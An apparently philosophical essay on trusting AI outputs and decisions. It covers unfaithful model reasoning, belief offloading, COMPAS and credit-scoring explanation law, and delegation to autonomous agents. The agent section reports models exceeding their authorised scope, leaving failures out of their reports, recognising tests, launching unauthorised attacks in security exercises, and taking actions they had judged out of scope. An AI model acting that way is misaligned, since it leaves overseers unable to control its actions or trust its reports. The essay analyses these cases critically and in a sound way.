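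Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

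The hints were artificial, and the models could answer many of the questions without writing much down. Written reasoning might be a better guide on problems that a model can't solve without it. But users often give similar hints. If the volunteer typed "It closed in 1959, didn't it?", the chatbot might repeat her guess, and its explanation might not mention this. She would do better to leave the year out of her question.

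A model's explanation may misdescribe how it reached an answer and still contain a good argument. The carrying method correctly shows that 36 and 59 make 95, however Claude reached that answer. A reader who follows the steps can justify the answer without relying on the model, much as a mathematician who has checked a proof needn't care how someone found it.

The volunteer's case is less straightforward. Suppose the chatbot explains that the summer timetable for 1959 lists trains at the station and the winter one doesn't. If both claims are true, the station probably closed that autumn, even if the timetables played no part in producing the answer. She now knows to look for copies of the timetables as evidence. Until she finds them, though, the chatbot's output is her only source for both the premises and the conclusion.

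True premises may not be enough when an argument depends on weighing evidence. The winter timetable might have left out the station because the track was being repaired, and trains might have returned the following spring. That fact would undermine the argument about the station, whereas no extra fact could change the sum of 36 and 59. A chatbot that produced the date first and the argument afterwards might easily omit the repairs. So the volunteer should check the evidence in the argument and also look for evidence against the date.

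### Belief offloading

The volunteer runs out of time and prints the date. She repeats it to visitors all summer, and by the next year she remembers it as something she knows about the village. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, would probably say that she has offloaded a belief. People offload memory when they save a phone number instead of learning it. They offload a belief when they rely on something outside themselves to form, keep or revise it. The paper develops the concept but does not measure how often people do this.

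It gives three conditions:

- Uptake. The person comes to believe a claim at least partly because of how the AI system presented, combined or recommended it.
- Formation. She reasons from the claim or acts on it.
- Integration. The belief lasts and continues to guide her at other times and in other settings.

The authors introduce all three as necessary, but they also treat offloading as a matter of degree and allow that it may begin before the belief has lasted. They worry most that the belief will later change others connected to it. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a rather expensive supermarket. He keeps shopping there, and eventually he and others see him as one of the "posh" people, though he would have chosen the cheaper Aldi if he had thought about what mattered to him.

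Guingrich and colleagues distinguish delegation, in which someone asks a system to collect the arguments about a policy but makes up her own mind, from offloading, which includes endorsing a claim primarily because the system endorsed it. This distinction is less helpful for a factual question like the railway station's date, because the volunteer has no arguments to weigh. If the stationmaster had told her the date, she would also have believed it primarily because he said so.

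The volunteer's belief would have met close equivalents of all three conditions if she had got the date from a historian. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system doesn't just pass on a belief that someone already holds, but generates or frames a claim that the user wouldn't have produced independently. But a historian who works out the date from old timetables also generates a claim that the volunteer wouldn't have produced. The conditions concern a belief's causes and effects, not the quality of the evidence for it. Someone who had checked a chatbot's record on thousands of similar questions could meet all three and still be reasonable to believe its answer.

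Offloading therefore needn't involve too much trust or too little attention to evidence. When it does go wrong, trust is sometimes the cause. A person who has stopped questioning a chatbot, in the way Nguyen describes, may keep a belief only because the chatbot continues to affirm it. But people can also offload beliefs to a system they have never trusted on the subject. In another of the paper's examples, someone asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to their partner. The chatbot suggests phrases, but it also describes the partner's behaviour as inconsiderate or immature. The user starts an argument and gradually comes to believe the partner doesn't respect them.

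This user wanted help with wording and never decided to trust the chatbot's judgement of the partner. Their mistake was overlooking how little evidence supported that judgement, since the chatbot had only one side of the story. Telling them to trust chatbots less might not have helped, because they may not have noticed that they were relying on one for anything except phrasing.

The volunteer can guard against the same mistake without deciding how far to trust chatbots in general. She can print "closed in the late 1950s" on the panel and write in her notes that the exact date came from a chatbot and is unconfirmed, so that she knows to check it when the archive reopens.

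## A score that decides a loan or a parole

The museum volunteer chose to ask a chatbot, and she decided what to print. Someone who applies for a loan usually chooses neither the software that scores her nor what the lender does with the score. A prisoner has just as little say when a parole board consults a prediction of whether he will offend again. Both have to live with the decision, whether or not they believe the prediction. They may have grounds for complaint even if the software has an excellent record.

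### COMPAS and Eric Loomis

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. It compares information about them with information about a similar group of people. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, notes that officials use such scores in decisions about sentencing, parole and rehabilitation.

According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting. His sentencing report included scores from a program that rated him at high risk of reoffending on every scale. The judge cited those scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

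Loomis could see his scores, but the developer treated its method for calculating them as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that this secrecy violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, because he couldn't challenge the program's scientific validity. He also objected that the program took his sex into account.

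The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis by seven votes to none. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer said he hadn't designed the program for sentencing. The court still allowed judges to consider the scores, provided they don't use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It found no violation in Loomis's case because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. Judges must also receive written warnings with the scores, including that some studies raise concerns about race and that Wisconsin had not tested the program on its own population, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*.

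The warnings may stop a judge from believing the score too readily, but they don't give the defendant any way to challenge it. A judge who knows that the weights are secret can discount the score, but he can't work out by how much. The defendant can't answer a score that still affects the sentence, and if it has no effect, the judge seems to have little reason to read it.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

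European law gives the person affected more rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where it permits them, she can usually give her side, contest the result and insist that a human being intervene. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what this phrase requires.

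A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she wasn't creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the company sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score showed that her credit was very good. She couldn't tell whether the company had given her false information or had left out whatever had counted against her.

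A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need to know. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that it could be appropriate to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have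 accepted her if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

The company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when that access would compromise a trade secret. In Wisconsin the developer kept its secret from both the judge and the defendant, so the judge couldn't weigh it against Loomis's interests.

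The Court recognizes this right mainly so that a person can contest a company's decision, which she can't do effectively without understanding why the company reached it. The Court's reason has little to do with making people trust credit scores.

The GDPR's right applies only if the decision is solely automated. A credit score can itself count as such a decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of a 2023 judgment. But the rule probably would not cover a decision by a loan officer who considers the score alongside bank statements and a letter from an employer.

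In many such cases, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a human made the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and some assessments of whether a person will reoffend. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

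The Act's duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties, so lawyers could dispute whether the delay affects it. Since Article 86 covers only systems that count as high-risk under the Act, a borrower would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

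### If eighty in a hundred default

An applicant who gets a clear explanation may still learn only that she resembles people who didn't repay. Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers with exactly her profile, 80 of whom defaulted, and knows nothing else about her. May he believe that she will default?

He may believe she will default if an 80% probability is enough for belief. But suppose 100 new applicants have the same profile. He has the same evidence about each of them, so he may believe of each that she will default. He should also be confident that about 20 won't. Philosophers call this conflict the lottery paradox, because someone could believe of each ticket in a big lottery that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Raising the threshold to 99% doesn't help, since the same conflict arises in a larger group.

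The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a related problem for courts in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. It is slightly more likely than not that he got in without paying, and civil courts generally decide on the balance of probabilities. Yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose. The case would be different if a steward testified that she had seen him climb the fence, even though stewards sometimes make mistakes.

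Martin Smith proposes that the difference lies in whether an error would need explaining. If the steward is wrong, something must explain it, such as bad light or a grudge. If the spectator turns out to have paid, nothing needs explaining, because 499 people did. The same is true if the applicant repays her loan, because 20 in 100 applicants like her do. On Smith's view, the lender can be 80% confident that she will default but isn't justified in believing outright that she will.

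Some philosophers reject this and think that a witness who is right 80% of the time supports a belief no better than an 80% statistic does. The lender doesn't have to settle the matter, because he can refuse her without believing that she will default. Suppose he earns £150 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £600 on each default. His expected return from lending to her is

0.2 × £150 − 0.8 × £600 = −£450.

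The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 20%. At 25%, he would lose £37.50 on average, so he would have a good commercial reason to refuse someone he thinks will probably repay. He may have concluded only that the loan isn't worth the risk, though a rejected applicant may suppose he has concluded something bad about her.

Every prediction depends on facts about other cases. Even her own salary helps predict whether she will repay only because of how people with similar salaries have behaved. So if she objects that he is judging her by what other people did, that can't be her whole complaint.

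The applicant has a better complaint if the lender gathered too little information about her. Suppose 20 of the 100 past borrowers had paid their rent on time for six years, and only two of them defaulted, while 78 of the other 80 did. If the applicant also has this record, she belongs both to the full group, with a default rate of 80%, and to the smaller group, with a rate of 10%. Both figures are accurate. A lender who never asks about rent can therefore have perfectly calibrated scores and still turn away a woman on whom he would expect to make £75 if he knew her rent history. Whether he should have asked depends on how hard it would have been to find out and how much she needed the loan.

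The lender's records are also incomplete, because they show whether the people he lent to repaid, but not whether the people he refused would have. The 80 defaults must all have come from people who got loans, perhaps when he was less strict or the economy was worse. A parole board has a similar problem. If someone it releases commits another crime, the public may hear about it, but the board never learns which of the prisoners it kept inside would have stayed out of trouble.

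The Wisconsin court acknowledged that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Nearly all predictions about people have this limit, so it doesn't justify ignoring the score completely, but it is a good reason to keep the score out of judgements about what someone deserves. A sentence partly expresses blame, and Loomis can't deserve blame for crimes that people like him went on to commit. Parole is more concerned with future risk, so the score is more relevant there. Still, a prisoner who stands to lose years of freedom could fairly expect the board to look much harder than a lender would for evidence about him in particular.

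### Good reasons and actual causes

Suppose the lender has looked hard enough and refusing the loan is sensible. Some philosophers think he owes the applicant a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is correct, rather than an account of how the software reached it.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, develop this view for medicine. They imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussing it and tells his patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He is right about the treatment, and she has good reason to believe he is. Muralidharan and colleagues think he still acted as if he had authority over her body, and that he should have helped her understand why the treatment fits her values.

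Knowing how software arrived at a recommendation may not give a patient that understanding. In another example from Muralidharan and colleagues, a program recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy for Hal, who has cancer. An accurate explanation shows that the program gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in its training data. Hal may well dismiss the advice as absurd. But palliative care is right for him, because he loves food and wouldn't want to spend his last months with nausea and mouth sores. Muralidharan and colleagues would like a second program to offer reasons like these, whether or not they influenced the first.

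Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, extend the view to hiring, social care and loans. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An appeal judge, they say, assesses the reasons the trial judge gave, not whether he was really moved by sympathy for the police because he used to be a prosecutor. They also give an example of a transparent rule that nobody should accept, and understanding it makes it less acceptable. An algorithm for allocating donated organs weighs all the right factors but also gives a patient less chance of fair treatment if he drives a red sports car.

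Babic and colleagues are much less keen than Muralidharan and colleagues to automate justifications, although Savulescu is an author of both papers. Babic and colleagues think people have to choose between competing moral principles themselves. Automating justifications is also risky in practice, because a program that can write a plausible defence of any recommendation will write one for bad recommendations too, and a busy loan officer may not notice the difference.

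Asking someone to justify a decision can reveal a fault that an accurate description of the procedure would not. The credit-scoring company could have described exactly how CK's age and address affected her score, and the refusal might still have been ridiculous. To justify the refusal, someone would have had to explain why a woman with her finances couldn't be expected to pay €10 a month.

### A sound refusal for a forbidden reason

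The view is hard to defend when a decision is correct but was made for a reason that nobody should have used. Suppose an applicant's debts are so large that any careful lender would refuse her. This lender's software largely ignores debts and rejects her because it has learned to associate her surname with an ethnic group whose members default more often. The lender writes to her that her debts are too high, which is true and a good reason to refuse her. If she is entitled only to a justification, she has received one, but most people would think she still has a serious complaint.

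Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), who argue that justifiability trumps transparency, consider a similar difficulty. In their example, a bank tells Sam, a black applicant with a credit score of 680, that it refused him a loan because his score is below 720. The bank usually refuses white applicants in a similar position only when their scores fall to about 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal letter looks acceptable by itself. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the bank should regularly compare the reasons it gives in different cases, which would reveal the double standard without anyone looking inside the program.

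They add that looking inside the program wouldn't settle whether it was fair. Past injustice has left some groups poorer, so race may help predict repayment even after a lender has accounted for every other known factor. They think a program that uses race for this purpose can be procedurally fair, though its results may still be unjust.

Accuracy alone doesn't justify using a predictor. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that insurers couldn't charge men and women different premiums, even though the sexes differ in how often they claim. A society can decide that some accurate predictors are off limits because people can't change them or because using them would make an old injustice worse. A loan applicant then has an interest in knowing whether the lender used one, and she can't learn that from a list of good reasons for the refusal.

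Comparing decisions would probably expose Sam's bank, but it might miss the program that used surnames if everyone the program rejected on that basis was deep in debt. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept a similar result in another example, where a program secretly sets a higher threshold for Indian applicants but no Indian applicant has a score in the range where this matters. They say the bank's procedure is fair as long as the banker decides for good reasons. This is plausible if she reads the file and would have overruled the program had the debts been small. If she signs whatever the program recommends, nobody acted on the reason in her letter, and in a fully automated process there is no banker to act on it.

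The lender can often find out what a refusal depended on by changing one detail of the application and running it again. If the program accepts the application with a different surname, the surname made the difference. The lender can then restore the surname and reduce the debts to see whether they mattered too. These tests may miss some discrimination, because the program could infer ethnicity from a postcode or a first name. But they show some of what caused the decision, and nobody has to understand the program's inner workings to run them. They also resemble the explanation that the Court of Justice recommended to credit-scoring companies.

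The comparison with appeal judges is also weaker than Babic and colleagues suggest, because American courts sometimes examine motives. If a prosecutor appears to be removing jurors because they are black, he must give another reason, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one. An employer who lets race influence a dismissal breaks federal law even if he proves he would have dismissed the worker anyway, though she then can't recover damages or get her job back.

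Something similar seems right for the applicant with large debts. She has no claim to the loan, since a fair lender would also have refused her, but she is entitled to know that this lender treated her unfairly. So are other people with her surname who might apply.

### Whose trust and whose autonomy

In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's expert group made "explicability" one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. The group reasoned that explicability is crucial to users' trust and that people can't properly contest a decision without the information it provides. It recognised that explaining why a black box produced a particular output isn't always possible, and said that other measures, such as making the system auditable, might then be necessary.

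In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) gives two reasons for requiring explanations, each applying to a different group. People who use a system to make decisions about others, such as judges and loan officers, need explanations to protect their autonomy, here meaning their ability to accept, change or reject the system's recommendations. People affected by those decisions need explanations so that their trust can be warranted. Cheon holds that in both cases other duties can outweigh the duty to explain. Greater accuracy might justify using an opaque system for a medical diagnosis, for instance, and an emergency might leave no time for explanations.

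The first ground is persuasive, and *Loomis* illustrates it. The court was reassured that independent factors supported the COMPAS scores. But if a judge doesn't know how much a program relies on a defendant's criminal record, he can't tell whether the record is separate support for a high score or the main cause of it. He may count the same convictions twice, believing he has two sources of evidence. An explanation would help him avoid this, even if he didn't doubt the program's accuracy.

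Cheon supports the second ground with Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness. In that account, a trustworthy person is competent to do what others are counting on her to do, and she treats the fact that they are counting on her as a strong reason to do it. Software can't meet the second condition, so Cheon applies the account to the whole arrangement of developers, operators and institutions around it. People expect such an arrangement to make decisions fairly. He argues that if nobody can tell what a decision depended on, people can't know whether the arrangement has met that expectation.

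Robbins argued in earlier work that explanations should go only to the person using the system. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income, she may not know enough about lending to judge whether that is a good reason. Cheon answers that she may need an explanation even if it isn't enough by itself. This seems right, especially since she can take the explanation to a debt adviser or a lawyer.

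It is less clear that the explanation is for the sake of her trust. Cheon says he wants trust to be warranted, not merely greater. But if an applicant learns that the lender used her surname, the explanation has done its job even though it gives her good grounds for distrust. She also has an interest in her own autonomy, which Cheon's division does not emphasize. If she knows that two more years of steady rent payments would have got her the loan, she can plan for them. If she knows that the lender had the wrong address, she can correct it and apply again. *Transparency as design publicity* similarly connects understanding algorithms with being able to contest decisions made with their help. Someone can contest a decision without trusting the people who made it, and may want to because she distrusts them.

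Some complaints about scores concern belief, usually someone else's. Loomis's main objection was that he could not challenge the science behind a score that the judge was taking seriously. Better evidence of the program's reliability in Wisconsin would have partly answered him. Other complaints express distrust. CK had good reason to distrust a company that sent her a favourable score and then insisted it had told her enough, because it had a legal duty to inform her.

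Suppose a loan applicant trusts her bank, believes that 80 in 100 people with her profile default, and suspects that she would struggle with the repayments herself. She can still ask why the bank refused her and whether it would have lent to someone else with the same debts. The bank has used its power over her, and she wants reasons that she can examine and dispute, which more accuracy figures or reassurance about the bank's good intentions wouldn't give her. She is entitled to an honest answer even if it leads her to trust the bank less.

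## An AI agent allowed to act on its own

The loan applicant could dispute a decision already made, but a person who gives a job to an AI agent does so before it has decided anything. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. For example, the manager of a small theatre has cancelled Saturday's performance. At six in the evening, she asks an agent to refund everyone who booked, offer them seats on another night and update the records. The job will take about a thousand steps, and she will be asleep for most of them.

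The forager can decide whether to believe a mushroom label before picking the mushroom, because the label is a claim that is already true or false. When the agent issues a refund, it takes an action rather than making a claim, and the money has gone by the time the manager reads the agent's summary in the morning.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, illustrate the difference between a system that informs people and one that acts on its own. They describe an opaque system that flags possible threats for security services. If it flags an unarmed man, someone can look at the video, see that he has no weapon, and correct the mistake. If the same system is part of a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets, there may be nobody to stop the mistake from killing him. Wood and Rebera add that putting a person in charge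 doesn't always help. The supervisor may not understand the system well enough, may be too slow, as anyone would be in high-frequency trading, or may have become used to accepting the system's decisions.

When the manager goes home, she accepts a forecast that the agent will do nothing overnight that she would seriously object to. She needn't be sure of it, but she uses it as a premise because the hours she saves seem worth the risk. The premise is unusually open-ended because it covers situations she hasn't imagined. For example, it would never have occurred to her to forbid the agent from sending her customers' addresses to a rival theatre with seats to spare, but she would be appalled if it did.

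### A thousand steps

Suppose each step has a probability of 0.999 of being acceptable, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one says nothing about the others. The probability that all thousand go well is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So an agent that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right will still make at least one mistake on nearly two nights in three. The table shows how the chance of finishing a job without a mistake depends on the job's length.

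| Chance that each step is acceptable | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the manager wanted a 95% chance of a faultless night, the agent could make only about one mistake in every 19,500 steps.

Some mistakes matter more than others. If the agent misspells a name in an email, she can apologise. Suppose only 20 of the thousand steps can't be undone. If each step has a 99.9% chance of going well, the chance that all 20 do is 98%, which may be good enough for her.

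The calculation also changes if mistakes cluster. Suppose that on 99 nights in 100 the agent makes no mistakes, and on the other it misreads the date of the cancelled show and gets 100 steps wrong. It still averages one mistake per 1,000 steps, but the chance of a faultless night is now 99%, compared with 37% if mistakes were independent. The bad night is also far worse. With independent mistakes, five or more would occur in one night only about once in 270 nights, and a hundred practically never would. She could correct one slip every morning, but a hundred wrong refunds at once might empty the theatre's account.

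She therefore needs to know how often whole jobs go well and how bad the worst ones are, not just the success rate per step.

Her forecast could also fail because the agent behaves differently when people are watching it. Suppose 99.99% of its steps are acceptable in tests but only 99.5% in ordinary use. The tests would lead her to expect a thousand faultless steps on nine nights in ten, but she would get them on about one night in 150. Running more of the same tests would only make her more confident in the wrong number. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to avoid getting caught, because tests often differ from real work in small ways, such as invented customers with implausible names, and a model's outputs may depend on those differences. She needs evidence about how the agent behaves in conditions like hers, including when nobody is watching.

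### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had to make a forecast of this kind about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Mint, gives the fullest account. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It would go ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe, which OpenAI calls a problem of "scope authorization". It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

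Jain said there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. Suppose some of the theatre's refunds fail because the customers' bank cards have expired. A lazy agent would stop there and leave forty people without refunds, while an overreaching one would search the manager's old emails for their bank details and pay them that way. The manager wants something in between, but she probably couldn't have specified the exact limit in advance.

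The public evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra is limited. The *Journal*'s article doesn't give the rate at which the model overstepped, which could be one task in ten or one in ten thousand. Readers mostly have to take Jain's word for the finding. Her account has some credibility because companies don't usually want to announce that a new product is unsafe the day before their annual developer conference, but OpenAI may also have wanted to look careful after a bad summer. In July, hundreds of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

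On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable models, which it had paused in September after a separate incident, and had cut off their internet access. According to OpenAI's safety document for the new model, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most tests of conduct as GPT-6 Astra, released in early September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

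Both findings matter to the theatre manager. If a model can often recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence about what it will do overnight. The agent's report in the morning that it has refunded everyone is a claim she can believe or doubt. If she believes a report that leaves out twelve failed payments, she won't find out until the customers complain, so she should check the theatre's bank statement first.

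### Good answers and good conduct

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it told users that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. That score is good evidence that the model will solve similar problems, but it is very little evidence about whether the model will leave the manager's old emails alone.

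OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond what they were authorised to do by giving them difficult or impossible tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when the company's usual safeguards were off. GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a very different result when it tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before the release, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The model carried out serious unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the institute noted that signs the exercise wasn't real might have affected the model's behaviour.

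So GPT-6 Astra looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in one test and much more dangerous in the other. Both results could be accurate, because the tests put the models in different situations and counted different things. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's 0% would have badly mispredicted what the institute found. Even in the same situation, a result of zero doesn't rule out failures. An agent that fails in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through a hundred trials without failing.

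The institute also found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly reasoned that an action was outside its scope and then took it anyway. It justified this by saying, for example, that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. In these runs, the model could presumably have said correctly whether the action was allowed, but it failed to act accordingly.

Some skills that produce good answers also improve an agent's conduct. An agent that misunderstands "refund Saturday's customers" may refund Sunday's as well, and a better model is less likely to make that mistake. But it can also find more ways around an obstacle such as an expired bank card. Answers and conduct therefore need to be assessed separately, as they are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model. It has one chapter on hallucinations, where a model makes things up, and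 another on alignment, which covers whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users.

### Obligations that come from a function

The manager's forecast is a belief about how the agent will behave, and test results can support or undermine it. But delegation also resembles trust, because whoever takes on the task can use more discretion than they were given. Baier's babysitter did this when he started painting the nursery, and "scope authorization" is a clumsy name for the same fault.

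An AI agent has no goodwill, and Hatherley would say that it can't be trustworthy without motives. On that view, an agent that empties a theatre's bank account has merely behaved in a way its manager didn't predict. This description seems too weak, because the agent, unlike rain that falls after a dry forecast, has surely failed to do what it should have done.

The philosophers Simion and Kelp think accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or virtue are modelled too closely on people. In their view, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to fulfil its obligations, and a thing can get obligations from its function. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter, 2023) sets out this account before criticising it.

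They distinguish two sources of function. A knife has a design function because its maker intended it to cut. It also has what they call an etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives still exist partly because their cutting was useful to people in the past. A heart has only an etiological function. People can say that a heart isn't doing what it ought to do when it stops pumping blood, without believing that hearts have motives. Software that diagnoses cancer likewise fails in its obligations if it stops recognising simple tumours. The stronger a system's disposition to meet its obligations, the more trustworthy it is, and the context determines how strong that disposition must be before people can call the system trustworthy without qualification.

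Carter accepts that functions can create obligations of this sort, but he questions which functions count. Cancer software has the function of representing something accurately, but most AI systems don't. The function of YouTube's recommender system, for example, is to keep people watching, and researchers have found that it steers viewers towards conspiracy theories. If all functions count, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as people keep watching, but if only representational functions count, very few AI systems can be trustworthy. AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind program that solves programming problems, would then be excluded along with the recommender, which seems wrong.

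Like AlphaCode, the theatre's refund agent mostly does things rather than represents them. If the account covered only representational functions, the agent couldn't be trustworthy however well it behaved. The broader version can cover the agent, but applying it requires identifying the agent's function. If agents remain in use because they finish jobs, then finishing jobs is their function, and an agent that searches private emails to finish the refunds is doing what it ought to.

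Simion and Kelp could answer that agents remain in use only if they both finish jobs and stay within limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay within them. If companies keep making such decisions, staying within limits will become part of why the surviving agents exist, and so part of their function. The weakness of this answer is that an agent's obligations would depend on what companies will tolerate. A company that profits from a system's bad behaviour may keep it running, as in the recommender case.

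Their better reply to the recommender case is that trustworthiness is always relative to a task. The recommender may be trustworthy for keeping people watching but thoroughly untrustworthy for informing them, and only the second matters to a viewer who wants to understand vaccines. Carter's example then looks more like a warning to check what a system is for than a counterexample.

On this account, the manager can rightly say that the agent failed, even if it has no conscience. But the account can't help her decide whether to leave the agent unsupervised when she goes home at six. A cardiologist who knows that hearts ought to pump still has to examine a particular heart to find out whether it will keep pumping. A heart that stops also hasn't betrayed anyone, so the obligation Simion and Kelp describe involves much less than a babysitter's.

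### Handlers and dogs

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) focuses more on how people should come to depend on opaque systems. He writes mainly about soldiers, who may have to decide in seconds whether to use a weapon that nobody fully understands. He borrows a distinction from Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied the words people use for trust. *Performance* trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, while *moral* trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles without checking for civilians might earn performance trust but not moral trust. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. GPT-6.1 Astra had a similarly mixed record.

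Wood thinks soldiers should treat such systems roughly as a handler treats a military dog. Nobody can see how a dog reaches its decisions, and a well-trained dog may still disobey, but handlers depend on dogs in combat because they know them well. Wood points out that a pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. He argues that familiarity matters more than transparency here.

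Training affects how an animal does a job as well as whether it succeeds. A hunting Labrador told to fetch something will charge through whatever is in the way. A Labrador trained to guide a blind person will fetch the same object but put that person's safety first. The manager wants an agent like the guide dog, but she couldn't tell which dog she had from a count of the objects it fetched.

Wood proposes that handlers take part in a system's training and try to trick or break it to learn what makes it go wrong. In the field, the handler decides whether to let it act on its own. An officer can order him to use it, but he must refuse if using it would endanger civilians, and he is responsible for what it does. Afterwards he helps the technicians find out what went wrong and has some say in how they retrain it.

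Wood acknowledges that the comparison between dogs and AI systems has limits. A dog may make a mistake because it is frightened, whereas an AI system may make one because of bad training data, and the same fault can spread through every machine that runs the software. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. A dog can also be sincere with its handler, but it isn't clear that an AI system could be.

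The most doubtful part of the proposal is its reliance on gut feelings. A handler's intuitions are useful only if they match what the animal will do, and a feeling of familiarity can make people stop checking before they can predict well. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners aren't always good at predicting their pets' behaviour, even if they can tell when something is "off". People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and can recognise fear in a dog's posture, whereas an agent that is about to exceed its scope may write the same progress report as one that isn't.

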